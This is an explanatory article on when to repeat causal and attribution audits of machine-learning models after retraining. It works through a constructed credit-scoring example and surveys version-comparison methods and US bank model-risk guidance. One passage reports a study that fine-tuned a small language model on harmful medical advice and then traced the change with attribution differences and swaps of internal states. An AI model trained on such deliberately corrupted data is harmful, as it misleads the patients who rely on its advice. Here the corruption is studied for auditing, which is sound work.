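# When to repeat explanation and causal tests on a machine-learning model after retraining and deployment

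## What a causal audit tests and what retraining can change

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the model's outputs match past examples. An organisation then applies the model to new cases, for example to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, detect a tumour in a scan, or choose the next word in a reply. The trained model is usually too complicated for anyone to tell which inputs matter just by inspecting it. In a causal audit, the auditor tests proposed explanations of what drives the output by changing one input or internal component, holding the rest fixed, and measuring how much the output changes.

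The result of a causal audit describes the version of the model that the auditor tested. Lenders refit credit models on newer borrowers, developers fine-tune language models (train them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples), and software companies replace the models behind their products. Retraining, meaning any further fitting of the parameters, produces a different function, and the earlier findings may not hold for it. Researchers, regulators and companies disagree about how often to repeat the audit and whether repeating it is worth the cost.

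In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" more broadly, for evaluations of an AI system against set criteria, mostly after deployment. They prefer "assurance" for examinations that run throughout development. A causal audit has a narrower subject, and an auditor can do one at any stage where a working model exists.

### One model from data to retraining

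*Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) divides a model's life cycle into eight stages: data collection, data engineering, training, testing, release, deployment, monitoring and feedback. A hypothetical lender that wants to score loan applicants would go through them roughly as follows.

The lender collects records of past loans, turns them into numerical inputs such as income and a postcode index, and sets some of the data aside for validation. No causal test is possible yet because there is no model, but an auditor can already see which inputs rise and fall together. The lender then trains several candidates with different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree, and keeps the configuration that does best on the validation data. *Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless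 Architecture* (2026) describes the same selection step in an industrial system. Once the candidates are trained, the auditor has a function to intervene on, and an audit can still affect which candidate the lender picks.

A pre-release check is a test that a version must pass before the organisation puts it into use. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. They found that explanation methods for individual predictions were used mostly by engineers and data scientists, who audited models with them before deployment. Financial firms had to put every deployed model through an internal audit, and they wanted sensitivity analyses, which are close to causal tests. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor makes a small change to an input and looks for an unexpectedly large change in the output.

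Once the model is live, the lender monitors it for falling accuracy and for data drift, a change over time in the data the model receives. In the serverless system, significant drift, deteriorating performance or newly corrected data can start the retraining pipeline. The cycle then repeats and produces a new function.

If an audit starts late, the evidence it needs may no longer be available. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tested their audit procedure on a system that recommends calibrations for a safety component. The system was close to market, and the auditors could not obtain the actual data and all the models from its development because some no longer existed in accessible form. Without the old version of a model, auditors cannot run the same test on both versions and compare the results. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*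 (2026), a plan for a particle-physics laboratory, treats keeping and versioning every model's training data as part of routine operation.

Benbouzid and colleagues also want each audit report to set the conditions for the next audit. These can be a fixed schedule or a re-audit trigger, which is an event or measurement that obliges the organisation to repeat the audit. Their examples of triggers are use in a new social context and a build-up of complaints. They don't list retraining, but they do call for continuous auditing because development moves in fast iterations.

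### Attribution

An attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to a prediction. Occlusion is the simplest way to compute one. Take an applicant's record x, replace a single input with a baseline value, such as the average over all applicants, and record how much the output drops:

occlusion score of input j = f(x) − f(x with input j at its baseline)

If the output falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when average income takes the place of the applicant's own, income scores 0.5.

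Occlusion double-counts when inputs interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, uses the product f = x1 × x2 as a running example. If both inputs equal 1 and both baselines equal 0, removing either input drops the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion therefore gives each input a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the total change in output. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, avoids this by using the Shapley value from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. In the product example, each input gets a score of 1/2. Shapley values were the most common feature-importance score among the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed.

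Both methods require the auditor to decide what it means for an input to be absent. If the auditor moves the baseline in the product example to x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, x2 receives all the attribution because x1 no longer differs from its baseline. The model and the prediction stay the same. So a difference in attributions between two versions of a model is informative only if the auditor used the same method and baseline for both, and attributions can be unstable even then.

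### The causal test on an input

An attribution of this kind divides up one prediction. The causal test measures how the function responds to an input over many cases. Choose two values, a and b, for input j. For every applicant in a sample, compute the score once with j set to a and once with j set to b, leave all the other inputs at that applicant's own values, and average the differences:

effect of input j = average of [f(x with input j set to a) − f(x with input j set to b)]

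When an auditor changes an input, the size of the effect on the output is one measure of how strongly the model relies on that input. It is useful to keep the individual differences as well as the average, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, if a better postcode raises the scores of young applicants and lowers those of older ones, the average effect may be zero. An auditor can also change an internal component of a neural network and measure the effect on its output.

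The result of testing one input can depend on how the test treats the others. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that takes two binary inputs, x1 and x2, which are always equal in the data, and outputs x1. One version of SHAP fills in an absent input with the values that usually accompany the present ones (a conditional expectation). This version gives x2 a score of plus or minus a quarter, although the function doesn't use x2. Another version draws the absent input from its overall distribution, regardless of the present ones (a marginal expectation), and gives x2 a score of zero. Only the marginal version corresponds to an intervention on the model.

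Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to marginal expectations because they evaluate the model at points that never occur in the data, and so give implausibly large scores to highly correlated inputs. In the example above, the auditor has to feed in x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, a combination that never occurs. This seems unavoidable when testing what the function depends on, because two inputs that always move together can only be separated artificially. But a flexible model's behaviour far from its training data may be accidental and never affect a real applicant. A careful auditor therefore picks values of a and b that occur alongside the other inputs in at least some real records.

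A test that holds the other inputs fixed measures only the direct effect of the changed input on the output, as Loftus, Bynum and Hansen show in *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023). A rise in income might also let an applicant move to a more expensive area, which would change the postcode input, and the total effect includes that change. To compute the total effect, the auditor needs a causal model of how the inputs affect one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that attributions counting only direct effects leave out root causes that act through other inputs. These indirect effects matter to an applicant who wants to know what a pay rise would do. For comparing two versions of a model, the direct effect is the better measure because it doesn't require a causal model of the inputs, which could be wrong.

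### Causes of an output and causes in the world

An audit report can slip unnoticed from a claim about the model, such as "postcode drives the score", to a similar-sounding claim about the real world, such as "postcode affects repayment". Zhao (2024), in slides for a Royal Statistical Society webinar, treats explaining a machine and explaining the real world as separate problems. To explain the machine, he assumes the fitted function is fixed, which no longer holds once the model is retrained.

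An auditor can settle the claim about the machine by experiment, because the auditor can run it with different inputs. For example, the auditor can change the postcode input without changing where the applicant lives. Janzing and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing an applicant's true characteristics from the numbers that go into the algorithm. They need only one causal fact, that the inputs determine the output, and this is true by construction.

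Evidence about the world is harder to get than evidence about the model. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a case from Caruana and colleagues, who trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia. One rule-based model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital's policy was to send asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the better care lowered their death rate. A causal test on that model would correctly show that switching asthma from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk. But someone who concluded from this that asthma protects against pneumonia might send those patients home, where they could die without intensive care.

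Zhao and Hastie also explain when a model's behavior can support a causal claim about the world. Averaging a model's output with one input set to a chosen value uses the same formula as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard method for estimating causal effects from observational data. The result can be interpreted causally only if the model predicts well and the other inputs meet two conditions. None of them may be a consequence of the input under test, and together they must block every path by which a common cause could link that input to the outcome. The lender would therefore have to measure everything that influences both where people live and whether they repay, including family wealth. It cannot tell from the data alone whether it has done so. When Zhao and Hastie applied the method to Boston house prices, the predicted prices dropped once air pollution passed a certain level.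 They left open whether the drop was causal or due to some factor they had not fully adjusted for. The alternative is a real-world experiment, which lenders can rarely run.

Even a flexible model trained on clean data can get the direction of an effect wrong. Loftus and colleagues simulated graduates' salaries so that parental income raised them through school funding but lowered them directly. In a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on those data, the direct dependence of predicted salary on parental income was positive. A causal test would have measured the forest's behavior accurately but given the wrong direction for the direct effect in the simulated world.

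### What can differ from one version to the next

Fresh data are the most familiar source of change. New borrowers may repay for different reasons after a recession, and the inputs may correlate differently with one another. The random seed is less obvious. It is the number that starts the sequence of pseudo-random choices in training, such as a neural network's initial parameters or the records that each tree in a random forest sees. Run the same code on the same data with another seed and a different function usually comes out. (Ordinary linear regression is an exception, as it has a single best fit whenever no input duplicates the others.)

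Changing hyperparameters can directly change which inputs a model relies on. In a linear model, a penalty on the squares of the weights tends to spread weight across correlated inputs, whereas a penalty on their absolute values tends to keep one input and drop the others. A developer who switches penalties to gain a little accuracy may make the model use an input that the old version did not.

Large language models have more points where something can change. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen lifecycle steps, including pre-training on a broad body of text, fine-tuning, further training on human or AI feedback, and the filters and policy rules around the finished model. Many organisations do none of the training and use a provider's model over the internet. The provider can replace the model behind the same service, and customers,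 who can't see the parameters or training data, can only send inputs and compare outputs.

Changing the settings around a model can also affect test results, even if the model itself stays the same. A lender can move the cut-off for approval or change how missing incomes are filled in, and a chatbot's operator can rewrite its system prompt. If only the cut-off moves, causal tests on the score give the same results as before, but tests on the decision to approve or refuse may not. Data drift can change a result even when the software stays the same, because the test then averages over a different group of applicants.

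These changes can affect people who acted on an earlier explanation. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, describe a rejected applicant who learns that $10,000 more income would have secured the loan. The applicant earns it, but by then the bank has retrained the model, and the new version rejects the application again. They argue that such explanations assume a stable model and that most real applications violate this assumption. They base this argument on how the systems work and did not count cases.

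### Two credit models that nearly agree

Retraining can change a model's reliance on its inputs much more than it changes the scores, as a constructed example shows. The lender's model has two inputs, income x1 and a postcode index x2 that is higher in richer areas. Both are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Version A scores applicants by x1 alone. After retraining, version B scores them by 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2.

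The covariance of the two scores is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The variance of A is 1, and the variance of B is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.95. The correlation between A and B is therefore 0.95 / √0.95, or about 0.97. On a plot of one score against the other, the retrained model looks like the old one with a little noise. But raising the postcode index by one unit with income fixed leaves A unchanged and raises B by 0.5.

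| Measurement | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Score when x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of one more unit of income, postcode fixed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of one more unit of postcode index, income fixed | 0 | 0.5 |
| SHAP with marginal expectations (income, postcode) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SHAP with conditional expectations (income, postcode) | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The SHAP rows refer to the applicant in the first row and assume that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The last row, which uses conditional expectations, could mislead an auditor. A postcode index of 1 predicts an income of 0.9, so in version A the postcode is credited with 0.9 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, which averages to 0.45. An auditor using this variant of SHAP would see the postcode's share rise only from 0.45 to 0.5 and might well approve the new version.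 *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, also uses a loan applicant to warn that non-causal attribution can give uniformly high scores to a whole group of correlated inputs.

A total-effect analysis could also miss the change. If income accounts for the entire link with postcode, one more unit of income raises A's score by 1 and B's by 0.95.

Retraining can move a model between A and B fairly easily, because few applicants have an income that is unusual for their postcode, and only their data help determine how to split the weight between the two inputs. In an ordinary regression with two inputs, a correlation of 0.9 between them makes the variance of each estimated weight about 5.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

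The split decides the outcome for some applicants. Someone whose income is half a standard deviation above average, in an area half a standard deviation below it, scores 0.5 under A and 0 under B. If the lender approves everyone above the average score, the two versions give different decisions for roughly 7 per cent of applicants, again assuming normally distributed inputs. The causal test establishes that only B's scores depend on the address, but not which version the lender should prefer. The area may carry information about repayment that income lacks, in which case B could be the better predictor, or it may mostly stand in for ethnicity.

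## The case for testing every retrained version before release

Suppose the lender approved version A because a causal test showed that its scores do not depend on the applicant's postcode. Six months later version B is ready, and its scores correlate with A's at 0.97. The audit report is still accurate about A, but the lender is about to stop using A. Citing the report in support of B assumes that retraining did not make the scores depend on postcode, but in this case it did.

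The argument for testing every version generalises from cases like this. Nobody can predict from theory which inputs a complicated model will rely on after retraining, so the lender can only find out by testing the new version. Until it does, it is using an unaudited model, because its earlier audit covered a version it no longer uses.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that two sound studies support a joint conclusion only if the second starts from what the first established. If one study shows that A ignores postcode and another shows that B predicts repayment well, the two together give no reason to think that B ignores postcode. Reynolds writes that rapid turnover of models does not make evidence about an earlier one "applicable by default". The lender can reuse much of its audit of A, including the task definition, the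 rules for choosing cases and the scoring procedure, but it has to run the tests again on B. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of language models served by outside companies, concludes that an audit result "belongs to a date".

A retrained version needs testing even if its accuracy has risen. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) compared successive versions of text classifiers on a fixed set of paired inputs, each an original text and an altered copy. Many of the alterations, such as extra spaces or a typing error, should not change the classification. In one retraining, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.73. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly in their original form, the share still classified correctly after extra spaces were added fell from 0.69 to 0.45. The old version got fewer than half its cases right, so this was a much bigger jump than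 a routine refresh, and the test measures robustness rather than reliance on a named input. Still, a lender that looked only at accuracy would have approved the new version and missed the drop in robustness.

The every-version view seems too strong if it holds that the old audit no longer counts as evidence at all. If ten versions in a row have passed the same test, it is reasonable to expect the eleventh to pass. Some updates also provably preserve the audited property. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the owner tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to, and the auditor identifies the members of that class that have the same gap in approval rates between two groups as the current model. The owner could switch to any of those without changing the audited figure. However, two models with the same gap can rely on quite different inputs, so this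 guarantee would not help a lender whose audit was about postcode. These points are also compatible with a weaker form of the every-version view, in which the old audit is some evidence about the new model but not enough to approve it.

Testing before release matters. If the lender waits to see how B behaves in use, it will have refused some applicants because of their address by the time anyone looks. Reynolds makes the same point about high-stakes systems in general, arguing that learning from live consequences only shifts the burden of the uncertainty onto someone else.

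### Explanations as a required output of training

SE-ML, a project that collects engineering practices for machine learning, has turned the every-version view into a rule for developers. Under SE-ML's *Produce Explainability Artifacts as First-Class Training Outputs*, a training run that yields no explanations is incomplete, just as a run without accuracy figures would be. The pipeline generates four kinds of output automatically:

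- charts of which inputs matter most across the dataset
- plots of how the output varies with each input
- the same importance scores broken down by population subgroup
- typical correct and incorrect predictions, with an attribution for each

Developers store a model's explanations with the model, under the same version number, so that the explanations are still there if they go back to an old model. Colleagues who review a model are supposed to review its explanations too.

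This would supply the evidence that Benbouzid and colleagues found missing, but the lender could follow the rule closely and still miss the change from A to B. SE-ML recommends comparing explanations across versions when the model's quality drops. B's quality might not drop, so the lender has to compare them for every retrained version. The required outputs are also mostly attributions and plots, which can suggest a causal test but don't replace one.

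SE-ML offers little evidence for the practice. Its catalogue goes back to *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), in which Serban, van der Blom and colleagues identified 29 practices and surveyed 313 practitioners. The explanation practice was added later, and SE-ML marks it as "not ranked". SE-ML's *Insights into Recent Engineering Practices for Machine Learning*, a literature review covering the same idea, calls for broader empirical validation of the newer practices.

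Berente, Kormylo and Rosenkranz (2024) make a related proposal in *Test-Driven Ethics for Machine Learning*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM. They borrow from test-driven development, in which programmers build up a library of tests and run it as the software changes. Their library would cover fairness, privacy, interpretability and similar standards. They treat each iteration of the model as a hypothesis about its ethical effects, which developers try to refute.

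Berente and colleagues want several tests for every principle, because any single measure can mislead. For a credit model, fairness might mean equal approval rates for men and women, or better conditions for the least fortunate, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. When the results conflict, the developers discuss them with the people affected, including groups that usually have little say. After release, the developers record what they decided and look for new tests to add. Berente and colleagues admit that the procedure is expensive, and suggest starting with one principle and adding others in later iterations. They did not try it on a real system. Their proposal does not specify which tests to run, so a team could adopt it and never check which inputs drive the output.

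### From the old version to a decision on the new one

The lender could combine these proposals with researchers' tools for comparing versions into one procedure and run it at each retraining.

The process begins when the lender approves version A and saves the model, the code that prepares its inputs, a fixed set of test cases, the baseline values, and A's attributions on those cases. Alteron treats its own test set similarly. It computes a digital fingerprint of the file to detect later changes, and keeps the accepted version's results until a newer version replaces that version. The lender should add test cases for people whose income is unusual for their area, rather than rely on a purely random sample of applicants, because these are the people A and B disagree about.

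Once B exists, the lender computes B's attributions on the same cases with the same baseline. It is easy to change the baseline by accident, because a retraining pipeline often recalculates averages from the new data. If the average income among borrowers has risen from 40,000 to 42,000, an applicant on 50,000 is now 8,000 above the baseline instead of 10,000. The attribution for income falls by a fifth even if the model has not changed.

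The lender then subtracts one set of attributions from the other. The idea is several years old. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) measured the distance between explanations of a model before and after an update, and *IMACS* (2022) summarised such differences for pairs of image models. The AI company Anthropic compares the approach to the "diff" tools that let programmers review fifty changed lines instead of a million. The analogy is only partly right, because retraining can change every parameter slightly, while a software edit leaves the other lines as they were.

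A large difference in attributions is a reason to run a causal test. In the credit example, the lender would vary the postcode index in both versions and find that only B's output changes. The lender should decide before comparing the versions how large a difference calls for a test, or it will be tempted to explain away whatever it finds.

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on harmful medical advice, after which it recommended urgent care significantly less often. In one example prompt, "headache" had the highest attribution in the new version, but "mild" had gained the most influence since the old version. The researchers describe such differences as mainly correlational, so they also tested the effect of changing the model's internal states. The two versions' states differed most at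 the third-to-last layer. Replacing the new version's state at that layer with the old version's raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points, while the same replacement at an early layer had no significant effect.

They also trained a control model with identical settings on correct medical advice, and its rate of urgent-care recommendations did not change significantly. A lender could run a similar control by retraining A on its original data with a new random seed, to see how far attributions move when only the seed changes. The experiment was an easy case because the researchers had introduced the fault themselves. They recommend comparative audits for "material updates", which is narrower than testing every version.

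Statistical error can still distort a comparison when both versions are tested on the same cases. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied audits that measure whether an update has narrowed or widened a gap between groups. Suppose the old model approves 50 per cent of creditworthy applicants in both groups, and the new one approves 50 per cent in one and 55 per cent in the other, so the gap has widened by 5 points. With 2,000 creditworthy applicants in the first group and 500 in the second, an audit would on average report an increase of only about 3 points. The old model's true gap is zero, but sampling noise nearly always makes it look larger, so the audit subtracts too much for the old gap. Averaging the results of ten such audits would not remove this error.

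In a simulation of 2,000 audits, Ceross and Zhu replaced one standard method of computing uncertainty intervals with another. Correct firm conclusions rose from 78 to 376, and wrong ones rose from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that a gap had shrunk when it had not. So the lender should also commit to a statistical method in advance, and report the figures for each group as well as the gap between them.

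Someone then has to review the results, preferably someone who did not train the model. The reviewer has to decide whether the lender can defend B's dependence on the address, which requires some knowledge of lending law and the areas concerned. In the software development life cycle that *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes, people approve consequential updates and the pipeline handles the rest.

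The reviewer can release B, send it back for repair, or reject it. To repair it, the developers might drop the postcode index or penalise its weight and train again. The result is a new version, so it goes through the same procedure. Rejecting B means keeping A, which is possible only if A still works. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* points out that going back to an old model may also mean restoring the old definitions of its inputs. Even a version that passes can first score live applications without affecting any decision, then handle a small share of them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies a similar routine to language models, and reruns a fixed set of tests when the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change.

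Many pipelines compare a retrained model with the current one only on performance. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit-scoring system for small Malaysian businesses that retrains on a schedule or after a drift alert. If the new model beats the current one on a set of performance measures, the system deploys it automatically, at first to a small fraction of the traffic. Under that rule, B would replace A as soon as B predicted repayment slightly better.

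### How Delta-Audit compares two versions

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, developed a set of measures for the comparison step. They compute attributions by occlusion, with the same baseline for both versions. The models they study are classifiers, so the output in question is the score for one class, and they use whichever class the new version predicts. For each input j:

attribution change of j = (score of j in version B) − (score of j in version A)

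For the applicant whose income and postcode index are both 1, version A's attributions are (1, 0) and version B's are (0.5, 0.5), so the attribution change is (−0.5, +0.5). Both versions give the applicant a score of 1, so the output change is 0.

Hemmat and Fatemi summarise such changes over many cases. The simplest summary is the size of the changes, found by adding up the absolute changes over all inputs for each case and then averaging over cases. For this applicant, the sum is 1.

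*Rank overlap* compares the lists of the ten inputs with the largest attributions in each version. It is the number of inputs that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If the lists share nine inputs, the overlap is 9/11, or about 0.82. The measure is useless for the credit model, which has only two inputs, because the overlap is always 1. It is also fairly insensitive for a model with thirteen inputs, because any two top-ten lists must share at least seven.

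*Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how much the distribution of attributions across inputs has changed. Dividing each version's absolute attributions by their total gives shares of (1, 0) for A and (0.5, 0.5) for B, and averaging the two gives a midpoint of (0.75, 0.25). The sum of p × ln(p/m) over the inputs measures how far a version's shares p are from the midpoint m. This sum is 0.288 for A and 0.144 for B, and the divergence is their average, 0.216. The divergence can range from 0, for identical shares, to ln 2, or about 0.693.

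*Conservation error* checks the attributions themselves. It is the absolute difference between the sum of a case's attribution changes and its output change, averaged over cases. A large error suggests that interactions between inputs are distorting the occlusion scores. In the credit example, it is |(−0.5 + 0.5) − 0| = 0. It is also 0 for every other applicant, because both versions add separate contributions from income and postcode. In such models, the error stays at 0 however much weight moves between the inputs, as long as both versions give the same score at the baseline.

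The last main measure is the *correlation between attribution change and output change*, calculated across cases from the size of the attribution change and the absolute change in output. For the credit model with normally distributed inputs, it is about 0.05. For example, a rich applicant in a rich area has large attributions that change a lot from A to B, but the two models give almost the same score. If the correlation is high, comparing outputs would already show which cases the update affected most, but if it is low, the attributions contain information that the outputs don't.

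Under Hemmat and Fatemi's rules of thumb, an update is benign if the correlation is below 0.2, the size of the change is in the bottom quarter, rank overlap exceeds 0.9 and the conservation error is close to 0. It is risky if the correlation is below 0.2 with a medium or large attribution change, or if the divergence exceeds 0.15. The change from A to B counts as risky, so the lender would investigate. Rank overlap and conservation error alone would have shown no problem, because they were 1 and 0, their best possible values.

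Their rule for updates with a correlation above 0.6 and a medium or large attribution change is more questionable. They advise going ahead after a brief human spot-check if accuracy improves. A model that has begun to use a proxy for ethnicity, and whose decisions have shifted accordingly, could easily meet those conditions.

### What the 45 comparisons found

Hemmat and Fatemi tested the measures on five families of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, gradient boosting (which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and nearest neighbours (which classifies a case by the most similar training cases). For each family they made three pairs of versions with different settings and trained every pair on three datasets, giving 45 comparisons.

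Five comparisons had a rank overlap of exactly 1 and a conservation error of exactly 0. Hemmat and Fatemi present the changes in these comparisons as cosmetic and use them as sanity checks. But the two versions in each pair should be the same model. Two ways of searching for the nearest neighbours find the same neighbours. The two settings for the width of the support vector machine coincide once the inputs are standardised. In the Wine dataset, which has 13 inputs, one random forest tries √13 inputs at each split and the other log₂13, and both round down to 3. The zeros are therefore evidence that the code works, but not that the measures stay low after a small but real change.

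Substantial changes of settings gave much larger numbers:

| Dataset and change | Size of attribution change | Conservation error | Correlation with output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer, random forest, unlimited tree depth to 5 | 78.55 | 62.33 | 0.94 |
| Digits, nearest neighbours, 5 neighbours to 10 | 65.81 | 60.91 | 0.28 |
| Breast Cancer, gradient boosting, tree depth 3 to 5 | 17.49 | 11.45 | 0.35 |
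| Wine, random forest, unlimited tree depth to 5 | 10.93 | 8.00 | 0.98 |
| Wine, gradient boosting, tree depth 3 to 5 | 9.50 | 6.50 | 0.04 |

The highest correlation, 0.998, came from changing the kernel of a support vector machine on the Breast Cancer data (the kernel determines the possible shapes of the boundary between classes). The largest divergence, 0.357, came from the deeper gradient-boosted trees on the same data. Random forests changed most on average (mean size 36.2), and support vector machines changed least (2.2).

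These sizes are hard to compare across model families because the scores are on different scales. For a model that outputs probabilities, Hemmat and Fatemi use the log-odds, with a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. When all the trees or neighbours agree, the constant makes the score about 21, so a single dissenting vote can change it a lot. This probably explains some of the large values for forests and nearest neighbours. The conservation errors in the table are also nearly as large as the attribution changes, which by the method's own standard makes occlusion a poor guide to these models. Hemmat and Fatemi advise switching to another attribution method in such cases, but did not do so in the study.

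The correlation can also mislead. The paper's standard example of a cosmetic change is switching the support vector machine's width setting, yet on the Wine data this switch produced a correlation of 0.956, which the paper lists among its strongest results. Correlation ignores scale, so the result may reflect a pattern in rounding errors. An auditor should check the size of the change first and look at the correlation only if there is a change worth explaining.

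The datasets are small, with 569, 178 and 1,797 cases. Hemmat and Fatemi held out a fifth of each for testing, which is 36 cases for Wine. They say that their thresholds are not universal and suit tables with 13 to 64 inputs. They used one fixed random seed, so their results don't show how much attributions vary between two runs that differ only in their seed. Without that, a lender can't tell whether a given difference is unusual. They also did not run causal tests on the flagged updates over a range of realistic values, or check whether the updates they would call risky did any harm.

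The choice of updates matters most for the question of retraining. In all 45 comparisons, the two versions were trained on the same data with different settings. None of them tested a lender's typical scheduled refresh, which usually keeps the settings and uses data on new borrowers.

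## The case for re-testing in proportion to the change

A lender that retrains one credit model twice a year can audit every version in full, but a large bank may run hundreds of models and refit some of them every month. On the proportionate view, such a bank should repeat the full audit only after a material change, meaning one large enough, under a stated rule, to require renewed validation. After smaller changes, it should run less extensive tests. US bank supervisors, the US medical-device regulator and the European Union have all written rules of this kind, though they set different thresholds.

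Supporters of this view can accept that an audit of version A does not cover version B. Their point is that the amount of new evidence should depend on how likely it is that the model's reliance has changed, and on how much harm a missed change would do. A full audit is worth its cost if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the retraining changed the model's reliance in a way that matters, d is the probability that the audit would catch this, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the audit. On this reckoning, a small refresh of a model that decides mortgages may justify a full audit, while a complete rebuild of a model that picks who gets a marketing email may not.

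### Reviewers, small refreshes and false alarms

Most of the cost of an audit is the reviewers' time. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says that the people who validate a bank's models should have no stake in the result, know both the mathematics and the line of business, and have the authority to challenge the developers. Few people in any bank fit that description. A hypothetical bank that refits 40 models every month produces 480 versions a year. If a full audit takes one reviewer two weeks, and a reviewer works 46 weeks a year, the bank needs 21 reviewers who do nothing else. Auditing every routine refresh leaves them less time for a new fraud model that nobody has examined yet.

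Many refreshes probably change very little. Suppose the lender fits a linear model to the records of 100,000 borrowers, using income and the postcode index, with a correlation of 0.9 between them and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the postcode weight is 1/√(100,000 × (1 − 0.9²)), or about 0.007. Two fits on separate samples of that size would typically give weights about 0.01 apart. A jump from 0 to 0.5 would be practically impossible unless the borrowers or the training settings had changed. With only 1,000 borrowers, the typical gap would be about 0.1. So the lender has good reason to treat a routine refresh of a simple model on plenty of data as minor. No such formula exists for a neural network or a random forest, and a new random seed alone can change the function the model learns.

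False alarms are the other worry. Suppose one in fifty of the bank's 480 refreshes changes a model's reliance in a way that matters, and an automatic test catches 90 per cent of these but also goes off after 5 per cent of harmless refreshes. In a year it produces about 9 real alarms and 24 false ones. If the bank runs five such tests that err independently, and investigates whenever any of them goes off, it could get more than 100 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong will probably read the next report less carefully.

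The argument depends on these numbers, which are invented. If one refresh in five were material, about four in five alarms from a single test would be real, and ignoring the alarms would be hard to justify.

### US banking guidance before and after April 2026

Bankers usually call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It applied to every bank the two agencies supervised, in proportion to the bank's size and use of models. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, but a review could simply affirm the earlier validation. The agencies also thought it good practice to fully validate every model at a fixed interval chosen by the bank. Some banks may have read the yearly review as a yearly validation. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats a clarification from 2025 that community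 banks need not validate their models every year.

A bank had to validate a retrained model before using it if the developers had rebuilt the model or made a material change to its structure or technique. Adjustments and recalibration needed only an independent review. The Federal Reserve and OCC did not define "material", but the change from A to B would probably have counted as recalibration, since both versions are linear scores built from the same two candidate inputs and only the weights differ. The agencies also recommended comparing the forecasts of the old and adjusted models with what borrowers did, a test B would have passed if it predicted repayment better.

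Sensitivity analysis under the guidance might have revealed the change, but only if someone had written down beforehand that the expected effect of postcode was zero. Where appropriate, banks were to vary a model's inputs, check that the output stayed within an expected range, and repeat the check periodically while the model was in use. The agencies were mainly looking for unexpectedly large swings in the output, and B is stable, so a reviewer would not otherwise have objected to it.

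On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance is shorter and leaves more decisions to the banks.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of validation | Review of every model at least once a year; full validation at a fixed interval | No minimum; depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how far it changes, and practical limits |
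| Changes to a model | Validation of material changes before use; independent review of recalibration | No separate rule for material changes |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with repeated sensitivity analysis, comparison with other models, and study of cases where staff overrode the model | Ongoing, with frequency and scope that depend on the kind of model, new data and the model's importance |
| Explainability | Analysis of how variables and assumptions affect the output | "Interpretability measures" as one option for assessing a model's design |
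| Vendor models | Development evidence and test results from the vendor; more reliance on sensitivity analysis where the bank can't see the code | An understanding of the model's design, data and performance, with ongoing monitoring, even where the bank can't see the code |

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies now use "materiality" for the importance of a model, which they base on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A bank may need to do little more than list and monitor a model of low materiality. In deciding when to validate an important model, the bank should weigh several factors, including the frequency and scope of changes. But if a bank retrains its main credit model every month, there is no rule about which of the year's twelve versions need validation, which seems a step backwards for anyone who wants re-testing to follow the change.

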